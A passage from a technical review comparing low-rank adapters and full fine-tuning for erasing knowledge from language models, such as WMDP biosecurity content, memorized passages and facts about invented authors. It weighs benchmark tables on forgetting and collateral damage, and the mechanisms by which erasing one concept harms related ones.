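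The adapter model's remaining 4.7-point margin on biosecurity does not seem to indicate a large store of easily reached knowledge. Linear classifiers, called probes, trained to pick the right answers from the model's internal activations did little better than chance at every layer. An automated search for a nonsense suffix that would make the model answer a hazardous question succeeded on the original model within 200 steps but failed on the erased one after 5,000. However, further training on the forget set restored some of the knowledge.

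### Tuning, size and the missing effect of rank

Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method. Gandikota and colleagues chose their settings by testing adapters, and they describe no separate search for the full-rank run. They searched more widely for RepNoise, a rival method that combines gradient ascent with training that turns the model's representations of harmful text into noise. In a first search over its loss weights and learning rate, no run lowered the WMDP scores much without a severe drop in MMLU. They then tried a wider grid of 60 combinations, and the best run reached 29.7 on biosecurity and 53.3 on MMLU. A further search might also have improved the results for full-rank ELM.

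The most obvious possible explanation is that the learning rate was too high for full fine-tuning. The number of steps could also matter. If full fine-tuning reaches the sudden drop in knowledge sooner, a run of the same length leaves more time for damage after the concept is gone.

Either problem would make the full-rank weight change larger and so more damaging. The norms of the two changes would help show whether this happened, but the comparison reports only benchmark scores. It would be even better to plot MMLU against WMDP for many learning rates and stopping points, separately for adapters and full fine-tuning, and compare the damage at equal forgetting.

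The sweep over adapter ranks also casts doubt on the idea that limiting the rank protected MMLU scores. If it did, raising the limit should have caused more and more damage, but there was no clear trend. There could still be a rank effect, because the sweep may have stopped far below full rank, before the damage begins.

Another explanation is that adapters protect MMLU through features they have at any rank. Their gradients update two thin matrices instead of W, and the scaling factor α/r can limit how fast the change to W grows as r increases. If so, rank-4 and rank-64 adapters would do about equally well, and both could still beat full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The Zephyr results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a direct effect of rank.

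### Zephyr was a favourable case

The full-rank comparison covers only Zephyr, the model on which Gandikota and colleagues had chosen the layers. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge* also reports adapter results for three other models:

| ELM with adapters | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 1.9 |
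| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 4.9 |

The adapters did the least damage on Zephyr. On Llama3-8B they did more than twice as much damage and left a higher biosecurity score. Full fine-tuning might have done worse on these models too, in which case the gap would remain, but these results don't show whether it would have.

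A literary subject was harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues used ELM to erase knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B Chat, training on 3,000 passages from the novels. Accuracy on four-choice questions about the books fell from 66.4 to 38.3 percent, still 13 points above guessing, and MMLU fell from 47.0 to 45.3. They also ran RMU through adapters, trying several layers, strengths and learning rates. The best run left accuracy at 51.0 percent and MMLU at 44.2, so RMU erased less than ELM and did more damage to general knowledge. They warn that a more thorough search might improve RMU's result.

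RepNoise's results on Zephyr also suggest that adapters alone don't guarantee a clean erasure. RepNoise also used adapters, at rank 64, and matched ELM's biosecurity score exactly, but it left the cybersecurity score at 37.7 and lowered MMLU by 3.3 points more than ELM did.

### What happens without the retain loss

The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment in which Gandikota and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the ELM objective at a time. The last column gives the perplexity of the model's text on forget-set prompts:

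| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase targets | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
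| Random text for fluency | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |

These runs used adapters. The paper labels the row with all three losses "Full ELM", which a reader could mistake for full-rank training, but its scores are those of the adapter run in the earlier comparison. The paper had also set the rank to 4 for its experiments.

Without the retain loss, training the adapters reduced MMLU to 23.6 percent, slightly below guessing, and MT-Bench to 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. With the retain loss, MMLU was 56.6 percent for adapters and 45.2 percent for full fine-tuning. Removing the retain loss from adapter training lowered MMLU by 33.0 points, nearly three times the 11.4-point gap between the two methods.

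Low rank alone did not protect other knowledge here, since rank-4 adapters in four layers ruined almost everything the benchmarks measure. Each adapter can change its matrix's output for only a few input directions, but the erase loss does not stop those directions from being ones that ordinary text also uses, and it does not limit how strongly the adapter acts on them.

The experiment lacks a fourth case, full fine-tuning without the retain loss, which would help test whether adapters help only when a retain loss is present. That seems plausible, because a model with millions of free weights has far more ways than an adapter to keep its behaviour on the retain set while changing it elsewhere. If so, the low rank makes a limited retain set more effective rather than protecting knowledge by itself.

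The other rows show the effects of the remaining losses. Without the erase loss, the model still trained on evasive replies, yet its biosecurity score stayed at 64.8, so learning to change the subject does not explain the low multiple-choice scores. Without the fluency loss, erasure worked well, but the model answered the vaccine question with rows of dots. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, did not need the fluency loss.

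### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Overall MMLU is a poor measure of damage to neighbouring subjects because it averages over 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, the adapters' loss of 1.9 points would total about 108 points. Four neighbouring subjects, such as virology or computer security, could then each lose 27 points while the other 53 lost none. The total for full fine-tuning is about 758 points, which is more than four subjects could lose, so its damage must have spread well beyond the neighbours.

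Gandikota and colleagues measured accuracy on related MMLU subjects for the adapter run and for RMU, and found that both methods lowered it slightly. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge* described the two effects as similar, but a later version of the paper reports a smaller decrease for ELM. The researchers list reduced performance on closely related concepts as one limitation of their method and expect deeply interconnected subjects to be the hardest case.

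This measurement did not include the full-rank model. Its knowledge of neighbouring subjects probably got worse, since nearly everything did, but we cannot tell whether it got worse than its knowledge of distant subjects. The adapters may have protected neighbouring subjects in particular, or they may only have prevented the general collapse.

The boundary of the erased subject is also unclear. One WMDP biosecurity question asks how an Epstein–Barr virus protein contributes to cancer, a normal topic in cancer research. After erasure, Zephyr answered that the virus had mutated into a kind of computer virus. A wrong answer here counts as a success on the benchmark, although a medical student would see it as damage to a neighbouring concept.

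### An earlier test in image models

*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares interference at low and full rank in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A slider is a LoRA adapter that strengthens one attribute and weakens its opposite, for example to make people in an image look older. Its training target uses the same ratio as ELM, but with a pair of opposing descriptions in place of the novice and expert prompts. Users can adjust the adapter's strength after training.

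Changing age sometimes changed race or gender as well. To prevent this, they trained the slider on several versions of the same pair, each combined with a concept to preserve, such as the name of a race. They call this the disentanglement objective, and it does roughly the job that the retain loss does in ELM. They then removed either this objective or the limit on rank and measured the effect on 2,500 images:

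| Age slider | Complete method | No disentanglement objective | No rank limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in match with the requested age (CLIP) | 3.93 | 3.39 | 3.18 |
| Visual distance from the original image (LPIPS) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Share of images with changed race or gender | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

CLIP is a separate model that scores how well an image fits a description, and LPIPS measures how different two images look. Without the rank limit, unwanted changes to race or gender nearly doubled. Unlike in the language experiment, a stronger edit cannot explain the increase, because the full-rank version changed age less than the adapter did. The slider result is therefore the better evidence for a low-rank advantage, even though it concerns one attribute in an image model and the edit changes what the model draws without removing any knowledge.

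Explicit protection again mattered more than rank for the neighbouring attributes, since dropping the disentanglement objective more than tripled the unwanted changes to them. Rank mattered more for the image as a whole, with backgrounds and clothing changing most without the rank limit.

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace", meaning the smallest set of directions that controls the attribute. Their results show that the adapter caused less interference than the full-rank version, but not that its directions are the smallest set or that such a set exists for age. A different adapter might change age equally well through other directions, and the full-rank version may have done worse for reasons unrelated to how the model represents age.

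## Whether the low-rank advantage appears with other methods and models

Gandikota and colleagues' rank-4 adapters did far less damage to Zephyr than full fine-tuning did. Cha and colleagues found the opposite when they erased memorized text from smaller models. Some later comparisons favor low-rank training and others favor full fine-tuning, sometimes within the same paper. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in when the researchers stopped training.

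### Memorized passages in GPT-Neo

Cha and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a text collection called the Pile. Each forget set held 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, that are easy to extract from a trained model. The retain set was Wikipedia text. Training counted as successful once the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. It ran for at most 20 epochs, or passes through the forget set.

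They trained with gradient difference, and the adapters had rank 16:

| Model and training | Epochs | Forget-set tokens predicted (%) | Reasoning tests (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, original | – | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| 125M, full | 4.6 | 24.9 | 42.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| 125M, adapters | 8.6 | 20.6 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 129.4 |
| 1.3B, original | – | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
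| 1.3B, full | 12.8 | 30.9 | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| 1.3B, adapters | 19.3 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 31.8 |
| 2.7B, original | – | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| 2.7B, full | 8.0 | 28.3 | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| 2.7B, adapters | 14.0 | 20.4 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |

At every model size, adapters took longer than full training and did more damage. On the smallest and largest models they also removed more of the passages, which may explain part of the damage. The comparison is cleanest on the 1.3B model, where both methods removed almost the same amount. Its reasoning score fell by 4.8 points with adapters and by 1.4 with full training.

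Cha and colleagues describe the smallest model's results somewhat inconsistently. They write that plain adapters failed to forget the passages within 20 epochs, but their detailed results show failures on only some forget sets, though these occurred even at high ranks. They used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited full training better. However, they also report that training the adapters for longer or at a higher learning rate reduced the model's reasoning and dialogue ability.

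Adapters on only the attention query and value matrices were not enough to pass the forgetting test in time, while adapters on the MLPs passed much more often.

### A loss with a replacement for each token

Cha and colleagues proposed two repairs, which they call LoKU (Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning) when combined. One replaces gradient ascent with the inverted hinge loss:

L = 1 + p(correct token) − p(runner-up)

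The runner-up is the token, other than the correct one, to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss is bounded between 0 and 2. It falls as the runner-up becomes more likely than the correct token.

Differentiating the loss shows how it moves each token's score. Write p for the correct token's probability, p∗ for the runner-up's and q for that of any other token. One training step pushes the scores in proportion to these amounts:

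- correct token: −p(1 − p + p∗)
- runner-up: +p∗(1 − p∗ + p)
- any other token: +q(p − p∗)

Suppose that the correct token starts at 0.90, the runner-up at 0.05 and some third token at 0.01. Later in training, the three stand at 0.01, 0.80 and 0.05:

| Push on the score | Gradient ascent, early | Inverted hinge, early | Gradient ascent, late | Inverted hinge, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | −0.10 | −0.135 | −0.99 | −0.018 |
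| Runner-up | +0.05 | +0.093 | +0.80 | +0.168 |
| Third token | +0.01 | +0.009 | +0.05 | −0.040 |

Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's score most strongly after the model has forgotten it. By then, the inverted hinge loss barely lowers that score, and it also lowers the scores of tokens that don't belong in the sentence, so the model continues to write plausible text.

This works well for memorized passages, where any other wording is enough. It may work less well for erasing a broad subject. If the correct token is a technical term from virology, the runner-up may well be another, so the model would still be writing about virology.

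### Starting the adapter from the weights to be changed

The new loss reduced the damage from adapters, but training became even slower. Cha and colleagues suspected that randomly initialized adapters of low rank were too restricted to make the precise changes it requires. Their second repair chooses a better starting point:

1. For each weight in W, they compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on forget-set passages, square it and take the average. This is an estimate of the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on it.
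2. They do the same on the retain set and divide the first result by the second. A high ratio marks a weight that matters for the forget set but not for the retain set.
3. They add up the ratios in each row of W and take the square root, which gives one importance number per row. Keeping a separate number for every weight would require a slow iterative search.
4. They multiply each row of W by its number and find the best rank-r approximation of the result with a singular value decomposition. Undoing the row scaling gives the starting matrices B and A.
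5. They subtract BA from the frozen matrix, so the model initially behaves as before, and then train only B and A.

The starting adapter thus contains a piece of the original weights, which training can alter or remove. If B₀ and A₀ are the starting matrices and B₁ and A₁ the trained ones, the total change to W is B₁A₁ − B₀A₀. This change can have rank up to 2r, so a rank-16 adapter can produce a change of rank 32.

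The initialization may also work partly like a higher learning rate. Small steps ΔB and ΔA change the product BA by about ΔB·A + B·ΔA. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, so a step in A has no effect at first. With the new initialization, B starts nonzero, so both steps change the product from the beginning. The results with gradient difference fit this explanation. On the 1.3B model, the new initialization cut the adapters' training from 19.3 epochs to 7.8 but raised the final perplexity from 31.8 to 54.5.

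With both repairs, the adapters did much less damage. They still did not beat full training with the same loss:

| Inverted hinge loss | Forget-set tokens predicted (%) | Reasoning tests (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, full | 29.2 | 42.3 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| 125M, LoKU | 23.9 | 42.2 | 10.1 | 24.0 |
| 1.3B, full | 30.4 | 48.4 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 1.3B, LoKU | 29.6 | 48.3 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
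| 2.7B, full | 29.3 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.7B, LoKU | 28.5 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

LoKU erased slightly more of the target knowledge, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. It is a good method for someone without the resources for full training, but these results provide no evidence that low rank protects other knowledge.

### Invented authors and real people

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to LoRA, concluding that it generally preserves a model's usefulness better, with slightly weaker forgetting in some cases. Its scores let us check this conclusion more closely, because the study ran nine erasure methods with both full training and rank-8 adapters.

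One set of tests used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. A Llama-2 model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. Yuan and colleagues measured forgetting as one minus the model's average score on questions about the erased authors. They measured utility by combining its scores on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

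With gradient difference, the verdict depends on how many authors the model has to forget:

| Authors to forget | Utility, full | Utility, adapters | Forgetting, full | Forgetting, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The large gain at 5 percent came with half as much forgetting. Another method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", shows the same pattern. At 5 percent, adapters raised the model's utility from 0.00 to 0.75 but lowered forgetting from 0.80 to 0.26. With forgetting that low, it is hard to say that the knowledge was erased.

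In seven of the 27 pairs of runs (nine methods at three model sizes), full training and adapters differed by less than 0.02 in forgetting. The adapters had lower utility in six of these seven pairs, by about 0.15 in two and by 0.03 or less in the other four, even though Yuan and colleagues tried four learning rates for the adapters and only one for full training.

The results for real people are better for adapters. Here the model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the target was its existing knowledge of 20 individuals. The researchers protected 20 other people with the retain loss and tested the model on 20 more, which makes the utility score a direct measure of damage to neighbouring knowledge. They also ran five general tests, including MMLU. Six of the nine pairs had nearly equal forgetting:

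| Method | Neighbour utility, full → adapters | Average on general tests (%), full → adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.24 → 0.41 | 36.8 → 47.1 |
| Gradient ascent, tied to the original model's predictions on retained text | 0.13 → 0.02 | 31.1 → 27.8 |
| Training towards equal probabilities for all tokens | 0.49 → 0.46 | 52.9 → 53.9 |
| Preference training towards refusals, ordinary retain loss | 0.00 → 0.00 | 45.2 → 46.7 |
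| Preference training towards refusals, tied to the original model's predictions on retained text | 0.00 → 0.00 | 44.9 → 45.0 |
| "I don't know" training with extra protection for retained answers | 0.53 → 0.53 | 49.9 → 55.6 |

Adapters did better on general tests in five of the six pairs, by a large margin in two. On the neighbours, they were clearly better in one pair, clearly worse in another, and about the same in the other four. Low-rank training may therefore protect unrelated abilities without protecting knowledge of the people most similar to those whose facts were erased. But Yuan and colleagues report only one value per method, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

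### Two comparisons with contrary results

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, trained adapters on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". They describe this as lowering the probability of an undesired answer, but their formula raises the probability of the false one. The method therefore resembles knowledge editing. They count it as successful when the model stops giving the original answer, and they tested it on four sets of facts with 7-billion-parameter models.

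They made two comparisons with full training. One sets LUNE against full fine-tuning. The other takes an older method that also trains on negative examples and replaces full training with adapters, leaving the other settings unchanged. Each cell gives the forgetting rate and then the share of general ability retained, both in percent:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LUNE | Older method, full | Older method, adapters |
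|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT (invented family relations) | 88.7 / 90.2 | 91.2 / 95.1 | 91.6 / 92.2 | 89.3 / 91.1 |
| RWKU (real-world facts) | 85.1 / 89.4 | 88.5 / 93.7 | 85.0 / 89.5 | 83.7 / 88.6 |
| KnowUnDo (private information) | 89.0 / 91.5 | 91.8 / 95.6 | 88.9 / 93.1 | 87.4 / 92.0 |
| TOFU (invented authors) | 86.4 / 89.9 | 89.0 / 94.4 | 85.7 / 91.2 | 84.2 / 90.3 |

LUNE erased more of the target knowledge than full fine-tuning and preserved more of the rest, so weaker erasure can't explain its advantage. But switching the older method to adapters made both erasure and retention slightly worse on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to LUNE's more varied examples and adapter-specific choices, including the rank, the matrices to adapt and early stopping. If they are right, LUNE's advantage came from this setup rather than from low-rank adapters alone, which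 both methods used.

LUNE's theoretical argument for low rank is also weak. The paper describes LoRA as projecting each update onto the subspace of low-rank matrices, which would leave all perpendicular directions untouched. But low-rank matrices don't form a subspace. Adding two rank-one matrices usually gives a matrix of rank two, and adding enough rank-one matrices can give any matrix. LoRA's current factors, B and A, do restrict each training step, but they change during training, and nothing in LUNE's loss steers them away from directions that other knowledge uses.

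The same group's *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more familiar trade-off, in which the methods that forgot more kept less general ability. On RWKU, an update with the full gradient made the model forget 84.7 percent of the target answers and kept 91.1 percent of its general ability. Rank-8 adapters trained on one prompt per fact reached 68.2 and 95.3 percent. With several paraphrases of each prompt, they reached 74.9 and 94.8 percent.

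Going from one prompt to several increased the adapters' forgetting by 6.7 points and reduced their general ability by half a point. If this trade-off stayed linear, the adapters would match the full gradient's forgetting with about 94 percent of general ability intact, which would be a real advantage. It may not stay linear, since the last part of an erasure could reduce general ability more than the first.

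The paper's own method makes it harder to attribute the advantage to low rank alone. It computes gradients for the adapters on several paraphrases and averages them. A second network, trained on a smaller model, uses the average to estimate the gradient for all the weights. The method then updates the full model in one step, so the final change need not be low-rank. It still had the best scores on RWKU, with 89.3 percent forgetting and 95.7 percent of general ability retained.

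### What happens as the rank rises

Gandikota and colleagues saw no clear effect of the adapters' rank. In other rank sweeps, a higher rank mostly strengthened forgetting. In *LUNE*, Liu and colleagues tried ranks from 2 to 32. Forgetting and general ability both improved as rank rose to 16, then levelled off.

In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu and colleagues varied the rank from 2 to 16. As the rank rose, forgetting increased on all four datasets, while general ability stayed almost flat on two and fell slightly on the other two. These results provide little evidence about low-rank weight changes, because the rank here controls how much information the second network receives about the gradient.

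Cha and colleagues provide more detail in their own TOFU tests, which used a different model called Phi-1.5. These are the results for LoKU when the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors. The third column measures how closely its answers about the other invented authors match the correct wording:

| Adapter rank | Probability of erased answers | Match with answers about other authors | Overall utility |
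|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The third column shows that the model forgot more about the other authors as the rank rose. Overall utility barely changed because it combines these authors with real authors and world facts, which were hardly affected. However, the sweep doesn't show that higher rank itself harms neighbouring knowledge. All runs had the same learning rate and number of epochs, and the higher-rank adapters erased more in that time. A rank-4 adapter trained until it had forgotten as much might have done the same damage.

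The choice of loss affects how much this extra forgetting reduces the model's overall utility. When the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors, raising the rank from 4 to 8 with gradient difference lowered the probability of the erased answers from 0.80 to 0.49 and utility from 0.50 to 0.44. With LoKU, the probability fell from 0.37 to 0.25 and utility only from 0.51 to 0.50.

### Why the results conflict

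Slow learning could explain why adapters look good in some of these experiments and bad in others. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that low-rank training acts as a regularizer in ordinary fine-tuning, keeping the model closer to its starting point. Cha and colleagues hoped that this would stabilize erasure, but it also hinders erasure, which has to move the model away from its starting point on the forget set.

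Under a fixed training budget, a slower method erases less and usually does less damage. This is roughly the situation in Yuan and colleagues' tests with 5 percent of the authors. When training must continue until the model passes a forgetting test, as with GPT-Neo, the slower method needs more steps and may lose its advantage. In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a few strong new directions in the weights. Prolonged training along a few such directions could plausibly have caused the damage in GPT-Neo, but nobody has shown that it did.

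The loss function also matters, because under gradient ascent a method that changes the model slowly may avoid collapse only because training ends first. A bounded loss removes this benefit. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, training towards equal probabilities for all tokens kept utility above 0.72 with both full training and adapters, however many authors the model was trained to forget.

The rank an erasure needs may also depend on the kind of knowledge. The GPT-Neo forget sets contain 32 × 200 = 6,400 token positions, and the inverted hinge loss pushes the model toward a different replacement at many of them. That may require output changes in many independent directions. Erasing a broad concept may require fewer, since the model can give the same useless output for every question about it. The GPT-Neo results are consistent with this. With adapters, the inverted hinge loss took longer than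 gradient difference at every model size, whereas with full training it was faster on the two larger models.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test should tune the learning rate and stopping point separately for adapters and full training, then compare the damage each causes at the same level of forgetting. It also needs several random seeds, to tell small differences from noise, and separate scores for neighbouring concepts.

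| Comparison | Equal forgetting | Separate tuning | Repeated runs | Separate neighbour scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, Zephyr | No | No search described for full rank | None reported | Not for full rank |
| Cha and colleagues, GPT-Neo | Same stopping test | One learning rate | Five forget sets | No |
| Yuan and colleagues, invented authors | 7 of 27 pairs | Adapters only | None reported | Yes |
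| Yuan and colleagues, real people | 6 of 9 pairs | For most methods | None reported | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, *LUNE* | No, adapters forgot more | Described for adapters only | Three seeds | No |
| Liu and colleagues, *Recover-to-Forget* | No, adapters forgot less | Shared protocol | Three runs | No |

None of these comparisons meets all four conditions. The tests on facts about real people come closest, and they support a low-rank advantage for general abilities but not for neighbours. Repeating them with several seeds would be an easy improvement.

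A fair comparison of this kind would show whether adapters beat full training, but not whether low rank is the reason. To test that, researchers would also need to train adapters whose rank equals the full dimension of the matrix. These would use the same product BA without limiting the rank of the change. If they protected other knowledge as well as rank-4 adapters did at equal forgetting, the benefit would come from the way adapters train rather than from their low rank.

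## Why removing one concept damages related ones

The usual argument for low-rank erasure is that it damages related facts less. Related facts have overlapping keys, so the gradient that worsens a model's performance on the forget set contains directions that related facts also use. Full-rank training can accumulate changes along many of these directions, while a low-rank adapter has only a few. A simpler explanation for any advantage is that full-rank runs make larger changes. There is good evidence that shared structure causes damage, but much less evidence that low rank avoids it.

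### How much the keys of different facts overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues showed in *Knowledge in Superposition* that a series of ROME edits shifts another fact's output by a weighted sum of the intended changes. The weight on each change is p, the overlap between the edited fact's key and the other fact's key. The other fact's output therefore stays the same only if every overlap is zero or the weighted changes happen to cancel.

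Some keys must overlap once a model stores more facts than a matrix has input dimensions. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 input dimensions, so at most 6,400 keys can be at right angles to one another, and any further key must overlap with at least one of them. Hu, Cao and their co-authors conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits. If the contributions are independent and average zero, the total should grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of edits, but still without limit.

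They measured overlap in real models by calculating p for every pair among 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama2-13B. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most were close to zero, but a few were very large. In GPT-J's first layer, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. According to them, an edit to that layer that makes French one man's native language does the same for the other.

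They interpret such pairs as closely related facts. However, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00, and in both pairs the two names end in the same characters. If the key comes from the subject's last token, as in ROME, a first-layer key may reflect little more than that token.

Overlap appears to shrink as models grow. Plots for three GPT-2 models and GPT-J show the values clustering more tightly around zero in the larger models. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values, also tended to rise with model size. Kurtosis ignores the scale of the distribution, so this trend alone doesn't show that overlaps got smaller. Together, the results suggest that an edit to a larger model should disturb most other facts less, though a few pairs may still overlap strongly. Size isn't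 the only factor, since the Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than some smaller models from the other families.

Early layers had less overlap than later ones by the same measure. This may also explain why Gandikota and colleagues' adapters worked best on early layers. A change there may do less damage because the keys are easier to tell apart, whether or not those layers store the target knowledge.

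All these overlaps are between keys after whitening, the rescaling implicit in ROME's formula. In two Llama-3 models, most whitened keys were nearly at right angles to each other, but the raw keys showed no such tendency. Ordinary erasure training uses the raw keys, so it probably involves more overlap than these measurements indicate.

### When overlapping keys lead to damage

Two facts can have similar keys without a change to one harming the other. *RepSelect* (2026) writes the weight change from a training step as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token. Each is the product of a key k and a vector g, the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. Suppose that gradient ascent takes a step of size η on one forget-set token. To first order, the loss on a retained token then rises by

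η (k_f · k_r)(g_f · g_r)

where f marks the forget-set token and r the retained one. If all the vectors have length one and both overlaps are 0.9, the retained loss rises 81 percent as fast as the forget loss. If the keys overlap by 0.9 but the output gradients are at right angles, it doesn't rise at all. A negative product would even lower the retained loss.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared these updates for different facts in Llama-3.2-1B. They calculated the update that would make the model forget "The capital of France is Paris", then measured its cosine similarity to the updates for other sentences:

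| Sentence | Similarity to the "Paris" update (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84 |
| The capital of France is Paris, in German | 54 |
| The same fact in Spanish | 48 |
| The same fact in Russian | 16 |
| The same fact in Portuguese | 4 |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8 |
| The library is quiet | −1 |

The update for Madrid, a different fact in the same wording, was far more similar to the Paris update than the update for the Paris fact in Russian was. The keys were very similar across facts, and the output gradients somewhat less so. Sondej and Yang point out that a model can make "Paris" less likely in many ways, including by losing the meaning of "capital" or the habit of giving an answer after "is". This is one example in a small model, and the damage was predicted from the updates rather than measured after training.

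Facts that overlap in the network may therefore not be the ones a person would call related. *PrivUn* (2026) reports something similar for private data. Making a model forget some people's details also affected other people's, but the pattern did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. A retain set that contains only obvious neighbours could miss some of the knowledge at risk.

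The damage also depends on whether the model has memorized the forget-set data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) separates forget-set data that a model has memorized from data it has never seen. The gradient on memorized data overlapped little with the retain-set gradient, while the gradient on unseen data overlapped with it broadly and caused most of the damage. One explanation is that gradient ascent on unfamiliar text has no specific memory to remove, so it weakens the general abilities the model uses to read the text.

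This result weakens the claim that removing knowledge must harm related knowledge. It also matters for concept erasure, where the forget set usually consists of long documents. Sondej and Yang note that existing datasets for erasing biological and cybersecurity knowledge contain mostly harmless text. Some of the damage to general virology knowledge could come from training the model to do badly on virology papers, rather than from a close tie between virology and weapons knowledge.

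The overlap between gradients also depends on how a model learned. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Before grokking, the forget and retain gradients in two image classifiers had cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999. Afterwards, the two gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, and erasure was more selective.

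However, complete separation is unlikely in a language model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the importance of individual weights and finds that nearly every weight matters to both forget and retain data, in different proportions. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that when the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly along one direction of a weight change, a sufficiently small step along that direction cannot improve either forgetting or retention without harming the other.

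### Why damage is worst close to the forget set

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses linear regression to show how damage to a retained example depends on its distance from the forgotten one. The prediction for an example x is θ·x, and the gradient of the squared error on a forgotten example x_f is always a multiple of x_f. Gradient ascent on x_f therefore moves θ only along x_f, however many steps it takes, and the prediction for a retained example x_q shifts by a multiple of x_q·x_f.

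Dolgova and Stich compare the result with a model retrained without the forgotten example. The expected extra squared error on x_q is

(x_q · x_f)² × a constant

plus a remainder that vanishes as the data set grows. The constant is the same for every retained example. For examples of equal length, one with an overlap of 0.8 therefore suffers 16 times as much damage as one with an overlap of 0.2. The whole change here lies along a single direction, so limiting the number of directions couldn't have prevented the damage.

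Erasing the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits reduced its accuracy more on digits whose internal representations were close to those of 9. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same effect in language models, whose answers to retained questions changed more when the questions were closer to the forget set. An average over all retained knowledge can hide this effect, so *RippleBench* (2025) measures damage as a function of semantic distance from the erased concept.

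Training on the retain set may not fully repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich studied this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, with random labels on the forget set. In the limit of long training with vanishing weight decay, training on all the retained examples makes the model agree with the retrained one on those examples, but it can still be wrong on new examples that overlap with the forget set. This happens because the random labels still determine the model's behavior in directions the retained examples don't cover. If language models behave similarly, a model could answer the virology questions in its retain set correctly and still get others wrong.

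### A controlled test of entanglement

Most of this evidence comes from observing how much two sets of knowledge overlap. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead controlled the overlap in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other knowledge to different degrees.

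To do this, they used selective gradient masking. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, then treated the articles differently:

- On biology articles, which made up about 3.7 percent of the training text, only the reserved parameters received updates.
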